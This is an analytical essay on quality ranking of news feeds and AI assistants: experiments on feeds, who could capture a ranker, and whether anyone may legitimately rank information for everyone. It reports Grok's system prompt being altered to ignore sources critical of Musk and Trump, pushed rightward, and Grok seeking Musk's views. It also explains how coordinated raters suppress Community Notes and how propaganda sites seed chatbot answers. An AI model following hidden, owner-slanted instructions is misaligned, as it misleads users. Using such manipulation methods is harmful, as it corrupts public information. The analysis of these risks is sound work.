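Studies of ordinary social media use have found little sign that it makes people's beliefs less accurate. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined survey answers with records of online activity for two large groups of Americans, one followed around the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

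But Garrett measured how much people used the platforms, not how the platforms ranked what they saw. If a person reads one helpful news story and one false rumor, the effects may cancel out, even though a better ranker could have left out the rumor. Still, Garrett's result limits how much harm a quality ranker could undo. If current feeds don't make most people noticeably worse at recognizing falsehoods, replacing them won't produce a large improvement unless the new feed teaches people things they wouldn't otherwise learn. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tried that by adding reliable news to feeds, but people's knowledge of the news didn't improve.

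The benefits may be concentrated in a few people or decisions. If a ranker stopped one family in Eastgate from giving its baby contaminated water, that benefit wouldn't show up in an average of thousands of survey answers about national news.

### What an experiment on readers can't measure

All these experiments changed the ranking for only a small number of readers. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect. People who post learn which messages the ranking promotes, and over time this changes the posts available to everyone, including people who never use the algorithmic feed.

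An experiment on a small group of users can understate how much a platform-wide ranking change would reduce exposure to misleading posts, because it is too small to affect what people post. Suppose that 2% of a platform's posts are misleading, and that its engagement-based ranking raises their share of people's feeds to 4%. Researchers give a few thousand people a newest-first feed, which brings the share back to 2%, and measure the effect of that two-point drop. Then the whole platform switches to newest-first. Writers of misleading posts lose half their audience, some of them give up, and after a year only 1% of posts are misleading. Exposure has now fallen by three points, from 4% to 1%. The experiment couldn't have captured the last percentage point, because its treatment and control groups were both reading posts by the same writers.

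Switching the ranking could also have a harmful effect on what people post. A newest-first feed rewards people who post constantly, and any quality score gives writers a new target. If the accounts behind the misleading posts in this example responded by posting twice as often, those posts would again make up nearly 4% of the feed, and the platform would have gained almost nothing.

The incentives can be strong. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts from news organizations made up 27% of the newest-first feed but only 11% of For You, while posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. A newspaper that loses more than half its space in the feed has less reason to put reporters' work on X, and someone choosing between careful reporting and activism can see that the platform rewards activism. If a newspaper leaves X, its posts will disappear from the newest-first feed too.

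Brady and colleagues found that the engagement feed didn't significantly change what their participants posted, liked or shared. This result doesn't test Clementson's argument, because the researchers changed what 2,000 people read, while most of the people reading those participants' posts still had their usual feeds. A participant who wrote an angry post got about the same reward as before. To test the argument, researchers would have to change the ranking of a writer's posts for most of that writer's audience, then see what the writer does over the following months.

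Clementson argues that this is how weak results on persuasion can be consistent with serious risks to the whole system. The argument is plausible, and a platform could test it. But people can also use it as an excuse to believe in large effects that nobody has measured. The null results are still good evidence about what happens when only one reader's feed changes, as it does when a person chooses a different ranker.

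### Do AI assistants pull people toward expert opinion?

In 2026 several writers suggested that AI assistants might reverse some of the damage from social media. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* published a simulation in March, and Dylan Matthews and Dan Williams wrote about the same idea. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) explains the reasoning. Social media feeds reward engagement, while chatbots answer users' questions. Chatbot makers also depend on lawyers, bankers and other professionals who won't pay for a product that gets facts wrong. On this view, people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling should get better information, with less from the political fringe.

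Kotran has good evidence that enough people use chatbots for this to matter. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, about a quarter of American adults used one every day, and 42% used them to search for information. There is much less evidence about how chatbots affect their beliefs. A simulation can show what a chatbot tends to write, but not whether real people change their minds after reading it. Accuracy tests don't settle this either, because even a chatbot that debunks most of the false stories researchers ask about can only help people who ask.

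That is probably the weakest point in the argument. Kotran's main example is his father, who uses Gemini to check whether his medicines are safe to take together, wants to know the answer, and would suffer if it were wrong. A person who enjoys believing that the other party stole an election has no such reason to ask, and may keep scrolling. The business argument has a similar gap. A law firm will notice if a chatbot invents a court case, but it has little reason to care how the same chatbot describes immigration.

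It also matters whether people use assistants instead of feeds or in addition to them. If they spend less time on feeds, experiments that paid people to leave Facebook give a rough idea of what to expect. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. The participants weren't given a chatbot as a replacement, so part of any benefit from AI assistants could come from people spending less time on feeds, regardless of what the assistants tell them.

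An AI assistant could make people's beliefs about vaccines more accurate without changing how they feel about the opposing political party. It could also shift their attitudes on questions that have no correct answer by describing one side's position as the sensible middle. Someone who trusts experts may welcome the first effect and overlook the second, because both look like moderation.

The main worry about accuracy is that everyone will make the same mistakes. Suppose the two Eastgate residents, who guessed 30% and 70% when the truth was 50%, ask an assistant that says 58%. If each moves halfway toward that answer, their guesses become 44% and 64%. Their average individual error falls from 20 points to 10, but their combined estimate rises from 50% to 54%. If the city bases its budget for new pipes on the residents' average estimate, it will now spend too much.

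This harm occurs only when people's own errors would have cancelled out. If the residents had started at 60% and 90%, the same assistant would have moved them to 59% and 74%, and both their average individual error and their combined error would have fallen from 25 points to 16.5. An assistant that is wrong by a few points therefore helps a lot where most people are badly wrong in the same direction, as they may be about a popular rumor. It is more dangerous on questions where people disagree and the truth lies between their views, or where a few people know something the experts have missed.

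Researchers could measure much of this directly by randomly assigning several thousand people to ask an assistant about the news each day, read a feed for the same amount of time, or do neither. After a few months, they could separately measure the accuracy of people's beliefs, their attitudes and their hostility. They should also check whether people's mistakes had become more alike, because that could happen even if average accuracy improved.

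## Who could take control of the ranking?

Ranking can shift political opinions, as it did in the seven-week experiment with X's For You feed. A similar shift across a whole population could matter in a close election, so any ranker that serves everyone will attract people who want to use it for their own ends. Its owner can change it, and a government can order the owner to do so or put pressure on the organizations that supply its quality signals. Groups of users can distort the ratings it relies on, and publishers, campaigns and foreign states can write material for it to find.

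### Owners

The quickest way to alter an AI assistant is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each question. In February 2025, users of xAI's Grok noticed an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This was a ranking rule because it excluded sources for their conclusions, regardless of their reliability. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI withdrew the instruction after users pointed it out.

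On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. According to IT-Online, the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not say how someone made the change unnoticed. If xAI's account of both incidents is right, a single employee could change what Grok told everyone on X, so a ranker needs protection from its owner's staff as well as from its owner.

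In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions, and nobody called the changes unauthorized. One new instruction was to be "politically incorrect." *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11 the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left. Later changes brought Grok closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

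A prompt is therefore a crude tool. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably didn't want a third of its answers to move left. Training probably gives an owner finer control, and it leaves no instruction for users to find.

The owner's views can also influence a system's answers without anyone ordering it. That same month, users found that Grok 4 searched X for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. xAI said the model, when asked what it "thought," inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. The company rewrote the prompt to require independent analysis, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

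Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a more recent test of nearly 500 election races by Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of the races, while OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way. The researchers found that some Grok requests contained extra instructions that users couldn't see. Grok's lean might come from those instructions, its training, or the conservative sites it cited. When the researchers cut off its web access, Grok declined to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that the sources mattered a great deal.

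The owner of a feed can control the ranking even more easily, because changing one weight reorders everyone's posts. X's feed leans toward conservative posts, and outsiders can't tell whether that is deliberate.

### Governments

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies that use them to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy." The companies must display approved material in prominent places such as home pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. Those whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state. The same rules let users switch off personalized recommendations, but users can still be shown the approved material, because home pages and trending lists don't have to be personalized.

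A government can get this result without removing any posts. In the earlier example of two posts on X, the explanation of a water test scored 0.301 and the jibe at the mayor scored 0.494. If the company added 0.20 to the score of every state-approved post, and the state approved of the explanation, the explanation would score 0.501 and rank above the jibe, which would still be available to readers.

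American states can't easily pass a law like China's. In 2021 Texas and Florida restricted how large platforms could moderate posts, and Texas barred moderation based on viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. But the majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to make the mix of views fairer. NewsGuard (2026), in its own lawsuit, quotes the opinion's statement that the government has no business deciding "what counts as the right balance of private expression."

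The Court's majority declined to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no standards about content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to decide what is hateful. A company that writes a detailed definition of quality and has an LLM apply it is probably protected, but one that leaves the definition to the LLM may have a weaker claim to protection, so a state might have more room to regulate it.

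*Moody* also does not protect users from owners. The stronger an owner's right to rank as it likes, the harder it is for a legislature to stop the owner from slanting the results.

### The NewsGuard dispute

A government that can't tell platforms how to rank can still put pressure on the organizations whose ratings those platforms might use. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites to advertisers and others. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, its communications and every outlet it had rated since 2018. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before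 suing the FTC in February 2026, accusing the agency of punishing it for its journalism.

The FTC dropped the demand that April, but by then it had already turned to NewsGuard's customers. In September 2025 it approved a $13.5 billion merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG on the condition that Omnicom not withhold advertising from a publisher because of its political viewpoint unless a client specifically asks it to (FTC, 2025). WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted similar terms in April 2026, and Havas followed, so the orders now cover what the FTC calls the "Big Six" advertising agencies.

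The FTC's order against Dentsu counts opinions about the "veracity of news reporting" as political viewpoints, and it separately lists a publisher's adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party. Together these describe the ratings NewsGuard sells. An advertiser can still ask for those ratings, but an agency can't apply them for its clients by default.

The FTC denies that its demand was retaliation and presents the dispute as an antitrust matter. Its complaint alleges that, starting in 2018, the agencies used trade associations to agree on a common "Brand Safety Floor" instead of competing to offer different standards. This concern has some merit. If every agency uses the same list, a site with an unfairly low rating loses most of its advertising at once, just as a single ranker's mistakes harm everyone. But the orders do more than end an agreement, because they also limit what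 each agency may decide alone.

Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the merger condition while the case continues, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that at the hearing on October 6, 2026, NewsGuard's lawyer argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private companies. The judges asked him what harm NewsGuard had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal appears to be undecided. Media Matters, a nonprofit that had reported on advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts on X, did win an injunction against a similar FTC demand in August 2025, and an appeals court upheld it that October, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

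None of these orders applies to ranking, but a platform considering NewsGuard's scores for its feed can see what happened to the advertising agencies and may decide the scores aren't worth the trouble.

### Organized raters

Community Notes requires agreement between opposing sides, which makes it hard for one side to get a note displayed but easier to get one taken down. During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from posts by Conservative politicians, according to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on these posts unhelpful and often submitted their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Across 84 posts, including some by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, more notes than usual lost their Helpful status.

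Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were correct. Notes on political posts by well-known people also disappear fairly often without any organized effort, so the group probably didn't cause every removal. But the simplified Community Notes model from earlier shows how a small group could have this much effect.

Suppose 50 people on each side rate an accurate note, and it averages 0.9 on the plus side and 0.6 on the minus side. Its helpfulness score is the midpoint minus 0.3, or 0.45, which is above the 0.40 threshold, so X shows it. If 11 more accounts on the minus side rate the note Not Helpful, that side's average falls to 30/61, or 0.49, the score drops just below 0.40, and X stops showing it. To get a bad note displayed when it averages 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other, attackers would need 40 accounts that the software places on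 the low-rating side to rate it Helpful.

Eleven accounts are about 10% of the raters in that example. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated ratings and found that bad raters making up 5–20% of the total could suppress the notes they targeted. My arithmetic leaves out the ways X filters raters, so real attacks may need more people.

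Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving each rater a weight, ρ, that depends on their record:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

X's core model is the special case in which everyone's ρ is 1. To estimate ρ, the software takes a person's ratings, subtracts the part that generosity and viewpoint explain, and measures how closely the remainder follows the notes' estimated quality:

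ρ_u = (A + λ) / (B + λ)

A is the sum of each remainder multiplied by that note's quality, B is the sum of the squared qualities, and λ pulls ρ toward 1 for people with short records. If the top of the fraction is negative, ρ is 0. Suppose λ is 1 and someone rates 100 notes, each with an estimated quality of 0.5 or −0.5, so B is 25. If their remainders match the notes' quality, A is 25 and ρ is 1. If they rate at random, A is about 0 and ρ is about 1/26, or 0.04.

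Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, and when they added coordinated attacks to the data, the scores of the targeted notes moved much less. They also found that a simpler method, trusting people whose ratings are predictable, gave the most weight to the most partisan raters, who are easy to predict because they always vote with their side. The similar proposal by Alimohammadi and colleagues to reward consistency could have the same problem.

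The new method works best against careless attackers, and Goyal and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that honest rating is always the best strategy. In the example above, a person whose ratings matched the notes' quality on 95 notes and went against it on five would still have a ρ of 0.90. A patient group could therefore keep most of its influence over the few notes it cared about. Like X's filter, the method would also give less weight to an expert who is right when most raters are wrong.

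### Writing for the machine

A campaign can also influence the ranking by changing what the ranker reads. Marketers call this generative engine optimization, and the plan to surround chatbots with Mike Minogue's policy pages is an example. Radcliffe reports that in a survey covering 30 countries, 57% of communications professionals said they were writing more descriptive headlines so that AI search tools would cite them. The practice still seems fairly amateurish. Another survey he cites found that fewer than half of public relations professionals used consistent prompts to check AI models' answers, and only 31% had a testing schedule.

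Much of this is harmless or even useful. A clear headline helps human readers too, and voters benefit when a candidate explains a policy. It becomes an attempt at capture when one author publishes a claim in many places to make it look as if independent sources agree.

Publishing pages to sway an assistant works best on subjects that few people have written about. If 200 independent pages discuss a national tax and a campaign adds ten, the campaign's pages make up about 5% of the total. If only two independent pages discuss a local candidate's record, the same ten make up 83%. An assistant doesn't choose pages at random, but if nobody has reported carefully on a subject, it has no careful reporting to cite.

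Russia is the best-known example of a state that may be doing this. A network of websites called Pravda, which investigators have linked to a Russian state operation, publishes propaganda in many languages, and far more of it than human readers seem to want. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. Later that year, researchers reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation. The two tests used different questions, so both figures could be right. The researchers also found that chatbots tended to cite the network when reliable sources had little on the subject, which suggests that good reporting on neglected subjects is one of the better defenses.

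An assistant could also count the independent organizations behind a claim instead of the pages that repeat it, and tell users when it has found only one. But planted websites often imitate small local newspapers, so a system that ranks unfamiliar sites lower will also rank some real newspapers lower than they deserve.

### Where Meta should not introduce notes

How easy a ranker is to capture depends on the country as well as the design. In 2025 Meta asked its Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its decisions about content, which countries it should leave out when it expands Community Notes beyond the United States. Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends that Meta initially leave out countries with:

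- repressive governments and weak civil societies, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities;
- a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks;
- an ongoing crisis or long conflict;
- persistent obstacles to internet access.

The board also advises Meta not to introduce notes where it can't yet handle the local languages, or before a major election if its safeguards are too weak for the risks there. In a repressive country, a government that can identify contributors can frighten them into silence instead of having to outvote them.

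The board urges "extreme caution" where the divisions that lead to violence don't fit on a single scale. For example, the voters of two rival parties may mostly belong to the same ethnic majority and believe the same false rumor about a minority. A model that has learned only the party divide will treat their agreement as a sign of quality and publish a note that supports the rumor.

When the factors conflict, the board wants Meta to weigh the risk that notes will cause harm more heavily than the risk that they will fail to help. This is sensible, but many of the countries it would leave out also have the most dangerous rumors. They would still need fact-checkers, and Meta has reportedly renewed its fact-checking contracts for 2026 with less money. The board's advice isn't binding, and the board had little evidence to base it on, since Meta gave it only some general figures in confidence.

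### Raising the cost of an attack

The table shows how four design choices affect each kind of attack.

| Design | Owner | Government | Organized raters | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code and data | Changes are easier to detect | Secret orders are harder to hide | Odd voting is easier to find | Little effect |
| No staff override | No quiet exceptions for single posts | Officials can't ask for such exceptions | No effect | No effect |
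| Many dispersed raters | Fewer decisions are the owner's | More people to pressure | More accounts needed | Little effect |
| Several independent rankers | Users can leave | More companies to pressure | Separate attacks needed | Little effect if all read the same web |

Outsiders can come close to proving what code a company is running if it publishes its data as well as the code, but the code alone isn't enough. Anyone can download the Community Notes ratings, run the public code and compare the results with the notes that X displays. If X secretly overrode the result for a note, the two would differ. Outsiders can't do this for X's main feed, and Grok is even harder to check because a published prompt may be only part of its instructions. Open prompts still helped in February 2025, when users read them and found the instruction about Musk and Trump.

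Open data also helps outsiders find organized raters. They would struggle to find a group like the British one on Facebook, where the ratings aren't public. But attackers can study the open data and code to see how many ratings they need.

A ban on staff overrides doesn't stop an owner from changing the rules for everyone. In February 2025 Musk wrote that governments and the traditional media were gaming Community Notes and that he was working to fix it. If he changed the scoring, the change should show up in the public code or as a mismatch between that code and the published results. But the ban doesn't cover which notes people can vote on, and X's own accounts now write most of the successful ones.

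Having several rankers protects users better against a ranker's owner than against a government. A government that can regulate every ranker in a market may not find six much harder to control than one. The FTC, for example, obtained orders against the six largest advertising agencies. Rankers under different governments would be harder to pressure together, but most of a ranker's users then couldn't vote out the government that regulated it.

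Having separate companies rank information also does little to help if their rankers depend on the same ratings or pages. A false story on a topic that few other pages cover can reach several assistants at once, and a user who checks one against another will find that they agree.

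## What could give anyone the right to rank information for everyone?

People can object to a ranker even if nobody has captured it. Even if it had open code and an honest owner, and ranked news better than any editor, somebody would still have decided that it should order the news for a whole country. The people who live there could ask what gave anyone the right to decide that.

### Knowing best

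In *Democratic Authority* (2007), David Estlund calls the idea that knowing what should be done entitles a person to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows far more about appendicitis than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise has long been a tempting one.

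Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at telling which. But people disagree about who the better judges are. If knowing better were enough to justify power, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, should rule over everyone who doubts it. Estlund therefore holds that any justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which includes many mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones. Even if the pope knows God's will, a government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

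Like the pope, the owner of an accurate AI ranker will struggle to convince people who don't already accept the basis for the owner's authority. The owner can publish excellent test scores, but fact-checkers usually decide which answers count as correct, so the scores won't persuade people who distrust fact-checkers. Some of those people are unreasonable, but others remember expert mistakes, such as the advice to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergy, which was reversed after a trial found that eating peanuts early reduced the risk.

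The economist Bryan Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best," if true, is a much better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us." He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defense of democracy. That suspicion is fair, since the test's result depends heavily on who decides which views are qualified. Estlund had written in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that legitimate bosses exist. He denies only that expertise is enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

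Caplan's reply is strongest where anyone can see who knows best. If an AI system traces a "new" war photo to a ten-year-old news report, readers can open the report and check. Few political questions can be checked this easily. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. The system's owner therefore has a better claim to rank posts about the photo than posts about whether immigration lowers wages.

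Accuracy still matters to Estlund. He points out that if only fairness counted, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, since everyone would be equally unable to change the result. His model is the jury trial. A jailer should respect the verdict of a properly run trial even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to convict only the guilty. On this view, a ranker needs both a good record and a procedure that reasonable people can accept. It could then make mistakes without losing its legitimacy, but a perfect record wouldn't make up for an unacceptable procedure.

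### What judges keep from juries

Courts already control what evidence jurors see. An American judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. The philosopher Alvin Goldman named this practice "epistemic paternalism" in 1991 and defended it. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes a passage in which Goldman compares judges to parents who keep dangerous toys away from children. Goldman judges the practice by whether people end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. His other examples include schools, which don't give drug dealers equal time in health class, and the rules against deceptive advertising.

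Goldman wrote about withholding evidence, while ranking mostly changes its order. Elizabeth Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, counts ordering as epistemic paternalism too, because the order in which people receive evidence often affects what they conclude. She cites research suggesting that patients make better treatment choices when they see the most important information first. Order also affects attention. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) examined a feed that lists posts about research papers from newest to oldest, regardless of quality. Users were four times as likely to "like" the top post as one that got no higher than fifth.

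Jackson's definition requires the interference to be for people's own epistemic good, which means helping them to know or understand more. An engagement-based ranker interferes just as much, but to hold attention, so it isn't paternalistic. A platform that switches to quality ranking was already interfering with what people learn, and now does so for their benefit. This is probably the best argument for applying Goldman's defense to feeds. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, summarize a chapter by Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel that similarly finds Facebook's efforts against fake news paternalistic but permissible.

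The comparison with courts has limits, though. The rules of evidence are public, and lawyers for both sides know what the judge excluded and can appeal. Jurors accept the role for one trial and, as Pritchard notes, the defendant benefits most when they get it right. People reading a feed are trying to answer their own questions, on every subject, for years, and have no lawyer to tell them what they missed. Goldman himself thought that the case for control depends on the status and power of the controller, the scope of the control and the rights of citizens. The case for a ranker for a whole population is weak on scope, even if it is strong on everything else.

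A well-meaning controller can also cause damage without noticing. According to a summary of Joshi's *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), evidence on one subject affects how people reason about others, so interference in one area can distort their thinking elsewhere. Suppose a ranker moves down true reports of a vaccine's rare side effects because readers tend to exaggerate the risk. Readers may then judge that vaccine more accurately, but they may also conclude that regulators never miss anything and trust the next new drug too much. Joshi thinks that a controller needs an exceptionally strong grasp of the evidence to avoid this, and that few ever have it.

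### Mill and the unseen post

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion claims to be infallible. He objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the opposing arguments, not to feeling sure of the answer.

Mill argued that people can rely on a belief only because others have been free to attack it and have failed, so protecting a belief from attack removes the best reason for trusting it. He was answering the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be wrong, and so should also be able to suppress opinions they have good reason to think false.

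Part of Mill's case against censorship also applies to ranking, even though ranking leaves posts up and so silences almost nobody. He argues that people correct their mistakes when they meet facts and arguments, which "must be brought before" the mind to have any effect. A post on the nine-hundredth screen of a feed is legally free, but it can't correct anyone's mistakes if nobody sees it.

But Mill can't reasonably require a ranker to show everyone everything, since nobody could read it all. He notes that even the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint. A platform could do something similar by reserving a small part of its feed for well-documented posts that contradict the ranker's verdicts. If people see a billion posts a day and the platform reserves one view in a thousand, it could show 500 such posts to 2,000 people each every day. It could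 choose readers who know the subject. With such a system in 2005, a few pediatricians would have seen a good argument for feeding peanuts to babies.

### Power without commands

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by commanding them. A ranker doesn't command anyone, and nobody has a duty to read the top post, let alone believe it, so his question about authority might seem not to apply to ranking.

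Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, calls search engines, feeds and AI assistants "algorithmic intermediaries" because people reach each other and much of their information through them. He argues that the designers of an intermediary can decide what is possible within a conversation because the intermediary carries it, whereas a law influences it from outside.

Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where people live mostly online and can't break the rules because the designers have removed every forbidden option. It has no police and no orders to obey. Its residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to choose the options. Lazar concludes that authority is about the right to govern, by which he means settling, carrying out and enforcing a community's norms. A platform's ranker does this for public debate when it determines which kinds of speech get an audience.

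The power to rank information is unusual because it reaches as far as a language or a market does, yet one person can change it on purpose, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he decided to reduce the spread of polarizing posts on Facebook. It can also work unnoticed. When Piccardi's team reordered people's feeds on X, about three-quarters of them didn't notice. A law, by contrast, has to be public so that people can follow it, and they can break it in protest. The relationship between those who rank information and those who read it is also one-sided. *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) uses "epistemic domination" for cases in which one party controls another's evidence but not the reverse.

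Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because people also use platforms to harass and deceive each other, and somebody has to set limits. He doesn't think the principle of free expression is enough of a guide. Even a platform that leaves every post up has to decide which ones a million people will see. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, he calls for separate principles about how platforms should shape communication and distribute attention.

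Lazar would ask what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Training a model to act on good values addresses at most the first question. Meta's Oversight Board does better, since its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But it exists because Facebook chose to create it, so he thinks it has no authority to govern. He thinks only the community subject to the power can grant that authority, through democratic procedures.

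### Do people accept it?

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri (2026) treats legitimacy as a goal for regulators separate from alignment. Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues the right objectives safely, while legitimacy, in his sense, depends on whether the people subject to a system believe that those in charge have a right to be. He uses social media to show how far the two can diverge. It gave people new ways to speak and organize, but still ended in a crisis over why a handful of companies should set the rules.

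Abiri wants legislatures and other bodies that people already recognize to have a say in the rules for AI, and companies to explain those rules in terms that make sense locally. He also wants people to be able to get an impartial review of a decision. He claims that these measures give people a basis for trust, but not that they will produce it.

Abiri's definition has a weakness when applied to ranking, because a ranker can influence what people believe about it. A platform that moved criticism of its ranking down the feed might gain legitimacy in Abiri's sense while losing any claim to it in Lazar's. Public opinion is useful evidence about whether a ranker will last, but it can't establish whether anyone has the right to run it.

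Surveys suggest that people aren't enthusiastic about having their news selected by software, or by editors and journalists. In the Reuters Institute's 2023 survey, 30% agreed that having stories selected for them based on what they had read before was a good way to get news, down from 36% in 2016. Only 27% said the same of selection by editors and journalists. In the institute's 2025 survey, about a fifth were interested in using AI to get better story recommendations. People expected AI to make news cheaper to produce and more up to date, but those who expected it to make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected it to make news more trustworthy by 18 percentage points.

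These questions were about personalized recommendations and AI in journalism generally, so the answers don't show how people would react to a system that ranks by quality. But the low score for editors suggests that many people dislike having information selected for them, whoever does it. A company that wants to rank information for everyone can't assume that people have already agreed to it.

### Consent

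Estlund gives a good reason to doubt the simplest answer, that users agreed to the ranking when they signed up. John Locke argued that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits, but Estlund replies that a person can benefit without realizing that this counts as consent. Consent is meant to let people decide for themselves, so they can't give it unknowingly. Someone who gets an AI summary from a Google search has benefited from the ranking behind it but has hardly agreed to it.

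Better consent is possible. Greenwood and Garg's feed shows an explanation of their research and data collection on each of a user's first five visits. Users who refuse to share their data can keep using the feed. A platform could explain a quality ranker in the same way and let people turn it off.

Even perfect consent covers only the person who gives it. A voter who accepts a ranker can't consent for a neighbor who has never used the platform but lives under the same government. Consent works well in surgery because an operation mainly affects the patient. A ranker that changes what half the country talks about also affects people who never agreed to it, much as putting medicine in the water supply would.

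### A representative assembly

Asking a random sample of the public avoids some of these problems. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups by video and questioned experts, answering the same survey before and after. Meta held another community forum in October 2023, where about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. A smaller pilot in 2022 was closer to ranking information, since it asked Facebook users in five countries what Meta should do about misleading posts on climate change.

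An assembly of this kind does fairly well on Estlund's test. Its decisions are likely to be better than a coin flip because members hear evidence first, and people with very different politics can accept that members are chosen at random. It can't review individual posts, but it suits general questions, such as whether a ranker should distinguish between claims that most experts reject and claims that are plainly false.

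A single assembly for the world would provide little evidence of what any particular country wants. If 6,000 members were spread evenly over 32 countries, each country would have about 190. A majority opinion among 190 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and a minority that makes up 5% of a country would have nine or ten members. People can also decline to take part, and those who accept may be more interested in politics or have more free time at weekends than most.

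The larger problem is that Meta chose the topics and kept the final decision. The forums have the same weakness as the Oversight Board, since Meta could stop holding them at any time. To pass Lazar's test, an assembly would need the right to choose its own questions and a promise that the company couldn't easily break, probably one written into law.

### Public law

Unlike Meta's forums, a legislature has members whom voters chose and can remove, so a law about ranking comes from the community that will live under it. Abiri thinks a company can't supply this public authorship for itself, however good its procedures are.

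Mill would object, because he denied that a people has any right to control opinion, even through a government that agrees with it completely. He wrote of this power that "the best government has no more title to it than the worst." If he is right, a vote can't authorize a ministry to decide which side of a debate goes to the top of the feed. The FTC's dealings with NewsGuard and China's rules on "positive energy" suggest that his worry still applies.

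Lazar and Mill disagree less if the law sets rules for ranking information without deciding what ranks highest. Similarly, in a trial, the legislature writes the rules of evidence but leaves the verdict to the jury. A law could require a platform to publish its criteria or admit outside rankers. It could also require the platform to let people turn off personalization, as EU law does for the largest platforms. None of these measures depends on which party is in power.

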